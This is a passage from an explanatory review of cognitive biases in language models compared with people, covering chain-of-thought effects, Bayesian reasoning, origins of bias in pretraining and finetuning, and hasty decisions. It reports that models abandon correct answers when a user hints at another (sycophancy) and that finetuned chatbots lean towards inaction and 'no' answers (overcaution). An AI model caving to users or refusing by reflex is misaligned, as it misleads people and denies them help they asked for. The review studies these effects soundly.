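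Zhou and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more rational overall. The disagreement probably comes largely from the tasks. The puzzles that models now pass have a correct answer, which training can reward and many websites explain. The management decisions in Malberg's tests often have no correct answer, so there is less reason to expect better mathematics to remove the bias. A weak model may also look unbiased because it fails to process the cue. The smallest Llama model had low bias scores, but it chose no option in a third of the tests. All of Malberg's models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is better evidence that biases can grow than that they are still growing.

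### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Thinking aloud usually helps people solve problems, but on some tasks they do worse when they think aloud. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six such tasks to test whether chain of thought also hurts models. It hurt performance on three tasks and had mixed or no effects on the others. The table gives GPT-4o's results.

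| Task | Answering directly | With chain of thought | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% | Worse in most |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% | Worse in all |
| Learning labels with exceptions | 2.9 passes needed | 12.5 passes | Worse in all |
| Spotting a logical contradiction (largest set) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% | Mixed |
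| Judging when tilted cups will spill | 38% correct | 40% | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four flats | 61% correct | 63% | Better in two, worse in one |

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often do this without being able to explain how, and in some experiments they do worse when they try to put the rules into words. The largest drop in accuracy was 36 percentage points, from GPT-4o answering directly to o1-preview, which always reasons first. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points when it reasoned first is cleaner evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse, though it was never very good at the task.

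The face task used 500 sets of generated faces. The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five pictures. All five fitted the same description of age, hair and so on, so a verbal description was no help. All six models scored lower with chain of thought, although the drop wasn't significant for one. Two scored below chance even without chain of thought.

The third task is the most relevant to inductive bias. The model had to learn which of two labels went with each of ten vehicles, in up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got the whole list right by the second or third pass. When it used chain of thought, it still got only about eight of the ten right after 15 passes, even though its prompt contained all the correct answers.

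A model that followed the rule and ignored the exceptions would score eight out of ten. People who have to explain the labels also look for a broad rule, and learn more slowly as a result. The preference for broad rules is usually helpful, so the same useful bias seems to cause the same error in people and in GPT-4o. GPT-4o probably didn't copy the mistake from accounts of people failing at this task, though it may well have learned from human writing to explain things with broad rules. Clear instructions to match the licence plates removed the handicap, so GPT-4o could use the better strategy but didn't choose it on its own.

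The comparison with people isn't exact. In the original experiment, people gave their explanations after hearing whether they were right, while the models reasoned before each guess. Liu and colleagues also relied on published human results and did not test people on their enlarged sets of problems.

They explain the other three tasks by constraints that differ between people and models:

- **Logic.** In the original experiment, people without training in logic got worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. Models have read a great deal of logic, and chain of thought helps them use it. But Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best when answering directly, mostly got worse.
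- **Cups.** People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. The models probably have no comparable sense of movement, so reasoning in words doesn't displace anything better.
- **Flats.** People saw 48 statements about four flats, for four seconds each, and then had to decide from memory. The models had all the statements in front of them and could add up the good and bad points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score rose from 64% to 76%. Llama 3.1 got much worse, but mainly because it often gave no answer after reasoning.

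This account is sensible and fits Griffiths's prediction that a machine without a human limit should lack the matching human trait, but it hasn't been well tested yet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may have removed the effect, and suggest repeating the task about flats with a model that has to rely on a limited memory. If chain of thought then made the model perform worse, the case that memory is the cause would be much stronger.

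They also checked whether psychology is a good guide to where chain of thought fails. They drew 50 comparisons at random from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average drop in performance as their own 50 comparisons. Human failures therefore helped them find model failures, even though the human pattern didn't carry over cleanly to models on half the tasks.

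A "direct" answer may also contain reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working under any circumstances, but about a third of the answers to school mathematics problems were still long. Many of the long answers in their experiments contained reasoning. When they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, the measured benefit of chain of thought often changed substantially. For one commercial model on competition mathematics, it rose from 2.7 percentage points to 16.0. They didn't test Liu's tasks. If some of Liu's direct answers also contained reasoning, the true harm on the first three tasks could be larger than reported, and the small differences on the cups would be harder to interpret.

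No direct replication of the six tasks seems to have appeared, but several later studies are related. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed models short records of games and asked them to infer the rules. Some rules were ordinary and some were odd exceptions, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one of the odd chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored less than 25%.

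Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an error changes at each step of reasoning:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here γ is how far each step moves the answer, and α is how relevant the step is to the real problem. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, each step shrinks the error to 60% of what it was. If the model generates a misleading question, so that α is −0.4, each step makes the error 20% larger. This explains how more reasoning could hurt, but not why models would generate misleading questions about exceptions in particular. A bias toward broad rules might be the reason. The experiment is also less well controlled than Liu's because the reasoning models were different models, and at least two of them were fairly small.

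*SyntaxBench* (2026) avoids that problem by testing the same model with reasoning on and off. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95% on tasks about individual characters without reasoning and 89% with it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. Results also vary with the kind of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), extra thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means and hurt with some trick questions about physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about other people's beliefs. Limiting the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that length itself did some harm, although hard questions could also cause both long reasoning and failure. These studies confirm that chain of thought can hurt current models, but they are weaker evidence of a shared human flaw because they don't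 show that thinking hurts people on the same questions.

### Similar scores from different strategies

People and models may perform equally well but in different ways. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then guesses which button is biased.

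Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. By Bayes' rule, this chance rises to 37.5% if the button turns red once and falls to about 6% if it turns green. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, and to choose the most likely button at the end. This wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, and so did the best language models.

The researchers kept each player's evidence but replaced the final guess with the best possible one, which separated two kinds of loss that a final score combines. Any improvement measures how much the player lost by using the evidence badly, and the remaining gap to 67.8% measures how much they lost by gathering it badly. Several models with long reasoning used the evidence as well as people or better, but every model gathered it less well than people did. Longer reasoning cut the losses from poor use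 by 10.9 percentage points on average and those from poor gathering by only 3.0.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues found larger differences between models and people. They gave three reworded psychological tests to five models and 360 people. In one, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but lose money over time, and the other two pay less per draw but make money overall. All five models did better than people, and most came close to the best standard strategies. By the end, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which were worth the same in the long run. Each model drew more often from one of them, either the deck with rare large penalties or the one with frequent small ones.

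The researchers then fitted the same learning model to the choices of both the people and the language models. All five language models relied more on accumulated past results than people did and chose the best-looking deck more consistently. Four of them also reacted more strongly to losses. Measuring only loss aversion might have made these four seem like people with a stronger bias, although they learned the task faster and chose better than people did.

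In another test, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, and players bet on whether the box was red or blue. People bet about a quarter of their points when the colours were split 6 to 4 and much more when the odds were better. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% whatever the split. Betting as much as possible on the majority colour gives the highest expected score, because that colour always has better than even odds. Betting less when the split is close, as people did, lowers the average score but avoids large losses.

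Psychologists designed these fitted models for people, which limits what they can show about AI. If an AI model's settings differ from people's, that shows a difference in behaviour but doesn't prove a different mechanism. In Guiomar's game, longer reasoning moved the AI models' settings closer to people's. Looking inside the network can help, because an AI model could choose the right action without first forming the right beliefs. In an open model called gpt-oss-20b, Guiomar and colleagues found internal activity that followed the changes in belief predicted by their fitted model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) combines behavioural tests and readings of internal activity with interventions that change that activity.

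### Condemning a judgement one has just made

Cao and colleagues (2019) found a social error in which people use the proportions of men and women in a job to estimate who does it, but condemn someone else for doing the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using nearly the same wording, and reanalysed the original human data to compare the models with people.

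In the main experiment, each model was told about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. It estimated how likely each was to be the pilot, learned that one of them had talked to air traffic control, and estimated again. Like people, the models rated the man as more likely to be the pilot from the start, and they changed their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After some unrelated questions, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. A "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. People's median ratings of this judgment for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence were 3 to 4 on scales from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

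On average, the models appear to show the same hypocrisy as people, but more strongly. The details differ, though. People were less harsh when the job was butcher or firefighter, and did not significantly condemn the same judgement about construction workers, while the models condemned it for all three jobs. The models' ratings also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned the man or the woman first, but people's did not. In a separate test with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who said both were equally likely, while GPT-4o gave both about the same amount.

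Calling the models hypocritical is also questionable, because whether Person X is right depends on how often nurses perform surgery. Suppose the odds of being a doctor start at 2 to 1 for the man and 1 to 2 for the woman, and doctors are 20 times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. Learning that both performed surgery raises the odds to 40 to 1 and 10 to 1, so Person X is right that the man is more likely to be a doctor. But if nurses never perform surgery, both people are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0% in at least 99% of trials, while people tended to allow that some nurses do.

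By their own figures, then, the models were right to rate Person X as inaccurate. Vitali and Banaji consider a different objection, that the models may have inferred prejudice from the statement, and answer that each model had just made an equivalent judgement. But judging which person is the pilot, when only one can be, is not equivalent to comparing two people who are both certain to be doctors. The lowest possible rating for fairness still seems excessive, and the models may have learned from text or feedback to reject any statement of this kind. A fairer test would use a clue that leaves doubt about both people's jobs, such as having worn scrubs, and ask the model for its own estimate about the same two people before it judges someone else's.

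## Whether the errors come from text, tuning or the learning method

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces models' cognitive biases to three sources. Human writing contains the errors, and pretraining passes them on. The architecture adds others, because in most language models each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the order of information matters even when it shouldn't. Finetuning on human ratings then strengthens whatever biases the raters have. To find out which source produces a given error, researchers need to change one and hold the others fixed. This is hard for pretraining, since few can afford to pretrain a large model twice.

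### Swapping the finetuning data

The experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* avoids the cost of pretraining new networks by swapping only the finetuning data, a method the researchers call cross-tuning. They used two pretrained networks, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data are public. OLMo's instruction data, Tulu-2, consist of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's instruction data, Flan, cover more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers finetuned each network on each data set, using three random seeds per combination to vary the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. They then scored the twelve resulting models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg's tests.

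Each model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. If the instruction data cause the biases, models that share instruction data should lie close together. If pretraining causes them, models built on the same network should. The researchers measured this mainly with the silhouette score. For a single model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group, and b its average distance from the models in the other group:

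silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, about 0 when models are no closer to their own group than to the other, and negative when they are closer to the other. Grouping by pretrained network gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by pretrained network was significantly better than chance.

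The pretrained network therefore matters more than the choice between these two instruction data sets, but 0.104 still indicates weak grouping. Models built on different networks were on average only 12% farther apart than models built on the same network (1.327 versus 1.183). For instruction data, the difference was 4%. The researchers also scaled down the original finetuning by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models' averaged bias scores correlated at 0.49 with those of the original finetuned OLMo and 0.59 with those of the original finetuned T5, so most of the variation in the original scores remains unexplained.

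"Pretraining" also covers several things here. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they differ in size and design too. OLMo reads from left to right and learned to predict the next token, while T5 takes in the whole prompt at once and learned to fill in gaps. The experiment can't show whether a bias that all the T5 models share was copied from errors in T5's text or came from the way T5 learns, which might be a cause it shares with people. The researchers found the same grouping in finetuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike, so architecture is probably not the whole explanation. But the developers of those two models haven't published their pretraining text, so outsiders can't check it for the errors.

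### What finetuning adds

Two years earlier, a team including the same three researchers had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared pretrained models with their finetuned versions on three biases, including the certainty effect. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to take the first, which is worth $800 on average against $750. If both chances are four times as high, people tend to take the certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the latter is worth $3,200 on average. The bias score is how much more often a model picks the $3,000 option when it is certain.

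They also measured belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. The table gives the scores before and after finetuning.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

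Results for the third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. When the decoy favoured the cheaper product, the finetuned T5 chose that product more often, as people do, but when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, the model chose that product less often.

The pretrained models may have scored near zero because they were too weak to process the cue, not because they were unbiased. Finetuning may then have made them competent enough to show a bias they already had. Finetuning also doesn't always make errors worse. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) contrasts the bias seen after finetuning with the finding by Hagendorff and colleagues that the ChatGPT models mostly avoided the tempting wrong answers that earlier models gave.

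The cross-tuning result is compatible with the earlier one, because cross-tuning compares two instruction data sets and can't detect an effect they share. If any instruction tuning raised every model's certainty effect by 0.3, the distances between the models would stay the same. The strength of a bias could therefore depend mostly on finetuning, and its direction mostly on the pretrained network. Two biases fit this account. Finetuning had made OLMo favour the certain option less (−0.13) and T5 favour it more (0.17), and it had also moved their scores for belief bias on valid arguments in opposite directions. After the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still had negative scores on these two biases and most T5 models still had positive ones.

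*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tracks a different error through the stages of training. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to a wrong option when it gets the same question with a cue towards that option, such as the user's remark "I think the answer is B." A common explanation is that human raters like agreement, so finetuning teaches models to agree.

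In plain text, which both pretrained and finetuned models can read, the pretrained models caved often. Finetuning reduced caving in four of the six models and raised it in only one, from 33% to 43%. That increase was not significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. Finetuned models seem to cave more than pretrained ones in chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, but most of the pretrained models could hardly answer a question in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

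The researchers also looked for the attention heads responsible for the switches. These components bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In three models, resetting eight heads to their state without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%. The heads already had this role in the pretrained models. Finetuning a pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples made it switch in chat format as often as a model finetuned on 939,000 examples. The 200 examples contained no cues, so the model can't have learned to switch by copying them.

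The last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Human raters don't judge answers at that stage, so their preference for agreement can't directly explain the increase. If an error first appears after finetuning, then, the model may not have copied it from the finetuning data. These results are for multiple-choice questions, though, and the same heads played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers.

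### Changing the text and nothing else

To separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture, researchers need models that differ only in their training text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 such models in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, but they measured social stereotypes, not reasoning errors. Their tests use pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. A model with no overall preference would favour the stereotype in 50% of pairs.

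Changing the text made little difference. On one of the tests, a model trained on the Dolma collection favoured the stereotype 61.0% of the time, and a model trained on the DCLM collection did so 61.9% of the time. That gap of 0.9 percentage points is about the same as the standard deviation among ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random seeds, which was 0.84 points. The stereotypes could still come from the text, because both collections consist largely of English web pages, which presumably contain much the same stereotypes.

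Word counts provide better evidence. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly two words go together in the training text with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

If "Italy" and "lazy" each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they appear together in 0.02%, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. For each pair of sentences, the researchers compared the PMI of the stereotyped wording with that of the alternative. The higher the stereotyped wording's PMI was relative to the alternative's, the more strongly models tended to prefer the stereotype. This correlation was absent before training, became clear after 2,000 training steps, and persisted through finetuning. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills.

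A copied error should behave this way. It is much less clear whether the result carries over to reasoning errors. A stereotype can be a simple association between two words, but no pair of words obviously corresponds to the certainty effect, which is a change of choice between two problems. To find out, someone would need to vary how often people in the training text make that change and see whether the model's choices change accordingly.

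### Copying what people are said to do

Yechiam and Tarabeih instead varied reports of human behaviour in the prompt, which is much easier than changing the training text. They ran four studies, with 100 separate model runs per condition. The first two studies used the two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas.

In the first study, the prompt described a real human preference for 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, although the two currencies have equal value. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, the same as the lottery paid, in 37.5% of runs the models took it only if it was in the currency people preferred. That share fell to 17% when the sure amount was 5, so the models still sometimes followed people's preference when doing so halved their payout.

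In the second study, people took the larger amount, so their choices revealed no preference. The effect was about as strong as in the first. In every run, GPT-4o's written answer treated a choice of 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas as a preference for Tenits, so the copying began with a mistaken inference about what people preferred.

For the third study, the researchers invented an experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that paid $6 on tails and cost $2 to $7 on heads. Some prompts described people as loss-averse and others as keen to gamble. The researchers then offered the models the same tosses and calculated λ, which is roughly how many dollars of gain make up for one dollar of loss. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, for example:

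λ = (6/4 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.35

Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the prompt described loss-averse people and about 0.93 when it described gamblers. GPT-4o's averages differed less, at about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the stated number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

A careful statistician would also conclude from 43 people that the two groups differed, so this indifference to sample size need not be the sign of shallow copying that Yechiam and Tarabeih take it to be. About 40% of the loss-averse group accepted the toss with a $5 loss, compared with 80% of the gamblers, and with 43 people the standard error of each figure is 6 or 7 percentage points. A sample of four or five would have been a better test for shallow copying.

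The fourth study used real papers on loss aversion. With no paper, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. Its λ was 1.79 after it read an abstract reporting 1.96 for people, and 1.52 after it read the whole paper. After an abstract reporting 1.07, its λ was 1.04. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 with the paper reporting the least loss aversion to 1.17 with the one reporting the most.

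These numbers are weaker evidence of copying than they look, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that behaved like the people in the paper may just have been following that instruction. The first three studies, which didn't include it, are more convincing. The copying is also easy to reduce. When GPT-4o answered for all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the reports affected its choices only where gains and losses were equal, so copying didn't change its expected payoff.

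### Errors from predicting likely text

A model could make mistakes even if the text it was trained on contained none. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a system trained to predict text will tend to produce likely text even when the task has one right answer and likelihood is irrelevant. They compare this to the human taste for fat and sugar, which was useful when food was scarce but is harmful when food is plentiful.

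"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on equally hard rare ones. It also predicted that they would do better when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is. GPT-4's results fit all three predictions.

| Task | What varies | Accuracy, more likely | Accuracy, less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
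| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder but has no common use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model decodes a cipher imperfectly, so that the letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by 99 to 1. If the two sentences are equally likely as text, the right one wins easily. But if the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as likely as text, the odds for the right one are

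99/1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10

and the model will usually give the wrong answer. If it decoded perfectly, the wrong sentence would be impossible and its likelihood as text wouldn't matter.

The apple learner went wrong through the same arithmetic, and people also misread an unexpected word as a familiar one. But the prior can cause errors in models on tasks where it is less likely to affect people. Someone who decodes a cipher one letter at a time with a pencil has little reason to do worse on an odd sentence than on an ordinary one. McCoy and colleagues therefore advise against testing models only on the errors that people make, since such tests will miss errors that only models make.

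Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained specifically to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six more recent models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it, and the two Claude models made no mistakes either way. Tasks this easy can't show whether models still favour likely text. The disguised Monty Hall problem suggests that at least some do, since they gave the answer that fits the famous version.

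The training objective could also produce human-like errors. Belief bias, for example, could come from training on mostly true statements rather than from copying people's bad arguments.

Training a model on something other than human writing would help rule out copying. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a model trained on arithmetic whose internal representations could predict how people choose between gambles, and between money now and money later. But to make those predictions, the researchers used the representations to fit a statistical model to thousands of human choices. The human pattern may have come from that fitting, so the result doesn't show that arithmetic alone gives a machine human biases. The small network that Do and colleagues trained on puzzles is a better example, because it made some common human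 mistakes without seeing any human answers.

### When a model is more biased than people

Marin-Llobet and colleagues see models' exaggeration of human biases as a sign that cleaner training data wouldn't be enough to fix those biases. They cite, among other studies, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which deals with omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act.

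Cheung and colleagues first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Some were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and others set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. They showed a similar preference in the other dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates a job that helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

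Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found a second bias in the models, a lean towards answering "no" however the question was worded. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave a call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call. According to 404 Media, the difference between yes and no averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested for the human tendency to agree, also found a lean towards "no" in somewhat older models.

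However, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the two options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *OMIT the Action* (2026) also points out that Cheung and colleagues used only 13 pairs of moral dilemmas and tested models from few companies.

Does a bias larger than the human one rule out copying? It doesn't, because a model can copy people's probabilities exactly and still give the majority's answer more often than people do. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. If a model has learned that people choose an option with probability p, it will choose that option with probability

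q = p^(1/T) / [ p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) ]

At a sampling temperature (T) of 1, the model chooses each option as often as people do. If 60% of people choose an option, the model chooses it 69% of the time at T = 0.5, and the figure approaches 100% as T approaches 0. Finetuning can have a similar effect. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that finetuned models vary much less in their answers and have larger average biases than their pretrained versions, though the paper calls this soft evidence.

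Sharpening of this kind could account for some of Cheung's results but probably not all of them. If people lean towards "no" by 4.6 points, a temperature of 0.5 would turn that into about 9.2, close to the smallest gap in the models. Reaching 33.7 would take a temperature of about 0.13. No amount of sharpening moves an option that people choose exactly half the time, so the 99.25% needs another explanation. But the people in the experiment may differ from the people who wrote the training text, and averages over many dilemmas can hide strong leanings on some of them.

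Comparing stages of training is more informative than comparing the size of the bias. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Cheung and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. If these biases had come from the pretraining text and were later exaggerated, the pretrained model should have had them in a weaker form. Pretrained models can look unbiased because they handle the questions badly, as they did in Gupta's chat format. This is a less likely explanation for Centaur, which was finetuned on questions from experiments.

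So these two biases probably come from chatbot finetuning, at least in Llama. The model could still have copied them from people if the feedback contained the same biases. But a rater may prefer a chatbot that gives cautious advice without being especially cautious themselves. In that case, the model has applied a rule about how chatbots should behave too widely, rather than copying an error from the rater or the training text.

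The new biases that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, which include stereotypes about invented groups, needn't have a human-like cause. Language models assign a high probability, almost by definition, to text that such models generate, so their preference for it could be another effect of learning to predict likely text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to give outside researchers copies of their models from each stage of training. Researchers could then repeat the three-way Llama comparison on the commercial models that people ask for advice.

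## Deciding on too little evidence

A learner can have accurate evidence and reason soundly from it, but still go wrong by stopping too soon. *Jumping to conclusions* means settling on a belief with too little evidence, given the stakes and the effort needed to gather more. Preferences like the apple learner's are useful because they let a learner decide after a few examples, but this also creates the risk of deciding too soon.

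Psychologists usually use the beads task to study people's habit of deciding on too little evidence. One jar holds 85 black beads and 15 red ones, and another holds 15 black and 85 red. The experimenter secretly picks a jar and shows beads from it one at a time until the participant is certain which jar it is. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*, a plan for reviewing this research, gives a common criterion by which anyone who decides after one or two beads has jumped to conclusions.

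People with delusions tend to decide sooner than others. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* summarises a meta-analysis in which people with psychosis asked for fewer beads before deciding than healthy people did, and those with delusions asked for fewer than those without. In *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, So and Kwok (2015) found that this haste did not extend to people who were prone to delusional ideas but were not patients. They tested 28 patients with delusions, 35 delusion-prone people and 32 people who were not delusion-prone. The patients decided soonest. The delusion-prone group decided no sooner than the third group, and decided later when the jars held beads in an 85:15 ratio.

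Some of the difference between patients and others may come from how researchers ran the experiments. For example, a patient who wants to get back to the ward may decide sooner than a volunteer paid by the hour. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies, of which only three clearly reported the test conditions and only two fully described how participants were paid.

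### When stopping early is right

Suppose the two jars are equally likely at the start. After one bead, a participant who names the matching jar is right 85% of the time. A second bead adds nothing on average. It matches the first 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), which raises the chance of being right to 97%. Otherwise the jars are tied again at 50%:

0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.50 ≈ 0.85

The third bead does help. Going with the majority of three is right whenever at least two of them point to the correct jar:

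0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

A learner that looks only one step ahead therefore stops after the first bead if there is any penalty for drawing another. It has to plan two beads ahead to see any benefit in drawing more.

Deciding when to stop based on the beads drawn so far works even better. The table shows which rule wins the most money on average at different prices per bead, with a prize of $10 for the right jar and nothing for the wrong one.

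| Stop when one colour leads by | Accuracy | Average number of beads | Best if each bead costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 | 71 cents to $3.50 |
| 2 | 97% | 2.7 | 16 to 71 cents |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 3 to 16 cents |

The two-bead criterion is a poor definition of an error, because whether it is a mistake to stop at two beads depends on what a bead costs. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* points out that healthy people usually ask for more than two beads, although two identical ones already make the answer more than 94% likely. If beads cost 50 cents each, healthy people are making a mistake by asking for more, but if beads are free, there is no reason to stop at two or even ten.

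A person may also stop early for other reasons. They may overrate the evidence, taking a black bead as near proof of the mostly black jar because its colour matches most of the beads in that jar. If so, they should also give too high a probability when asked for one. They may find the task tiring or awkward, which gives them a reason to stop that the experimenter didn't intend. A larger prize should then slow them down. Their choices may also be partly random. Someone with a 20% chance of blurting out an answer after any bead will answer within two beads 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), whatever they think of the evidence, and will sometimes name the wrong jar when the beads clearly favour the other. Finally, they may generally trust the first answer that comes to mind. If so, they should also say that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents.

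The number of beads drawn isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for machines. A program could easily give too much weight to a bead, but there is no reason to expect it to find the task awkward.

### Exploring too little

The beads task is easy to give to a language model, but the model has probably read about it, and the result would mean little unless the prompt stated the penalties for drawing a bead and for making a mistake. Guiomar's button game avoids the first problem because it is new. However, it fixes the number of rounds, so it measures how well a player gathers evidence but not when the player would choose to stop.

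Most of the work on models concerns a related choice between *exploring* (trying options to learn about them) and *exploiting* (using the option that looks best so far). Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied this choice in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, using the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only about one in 75 possible pairs produces anything.

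In 500 attempts, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models discovered 9 elements on average, the larger one 25, GPT-4o 35, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 177. People averaged 42 in only about 160 attempts each (29,493 players made 4.7 million attempts in total). The models had about three times as many attempts, which partly explains o1's lead and means that the other three were further behind people than the averages show.

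Pan and colleagues compared two reasons for choosing an element. One is that the player has hardly used it, which they score as

uncertainty = √[ log T / (t + 1) ]

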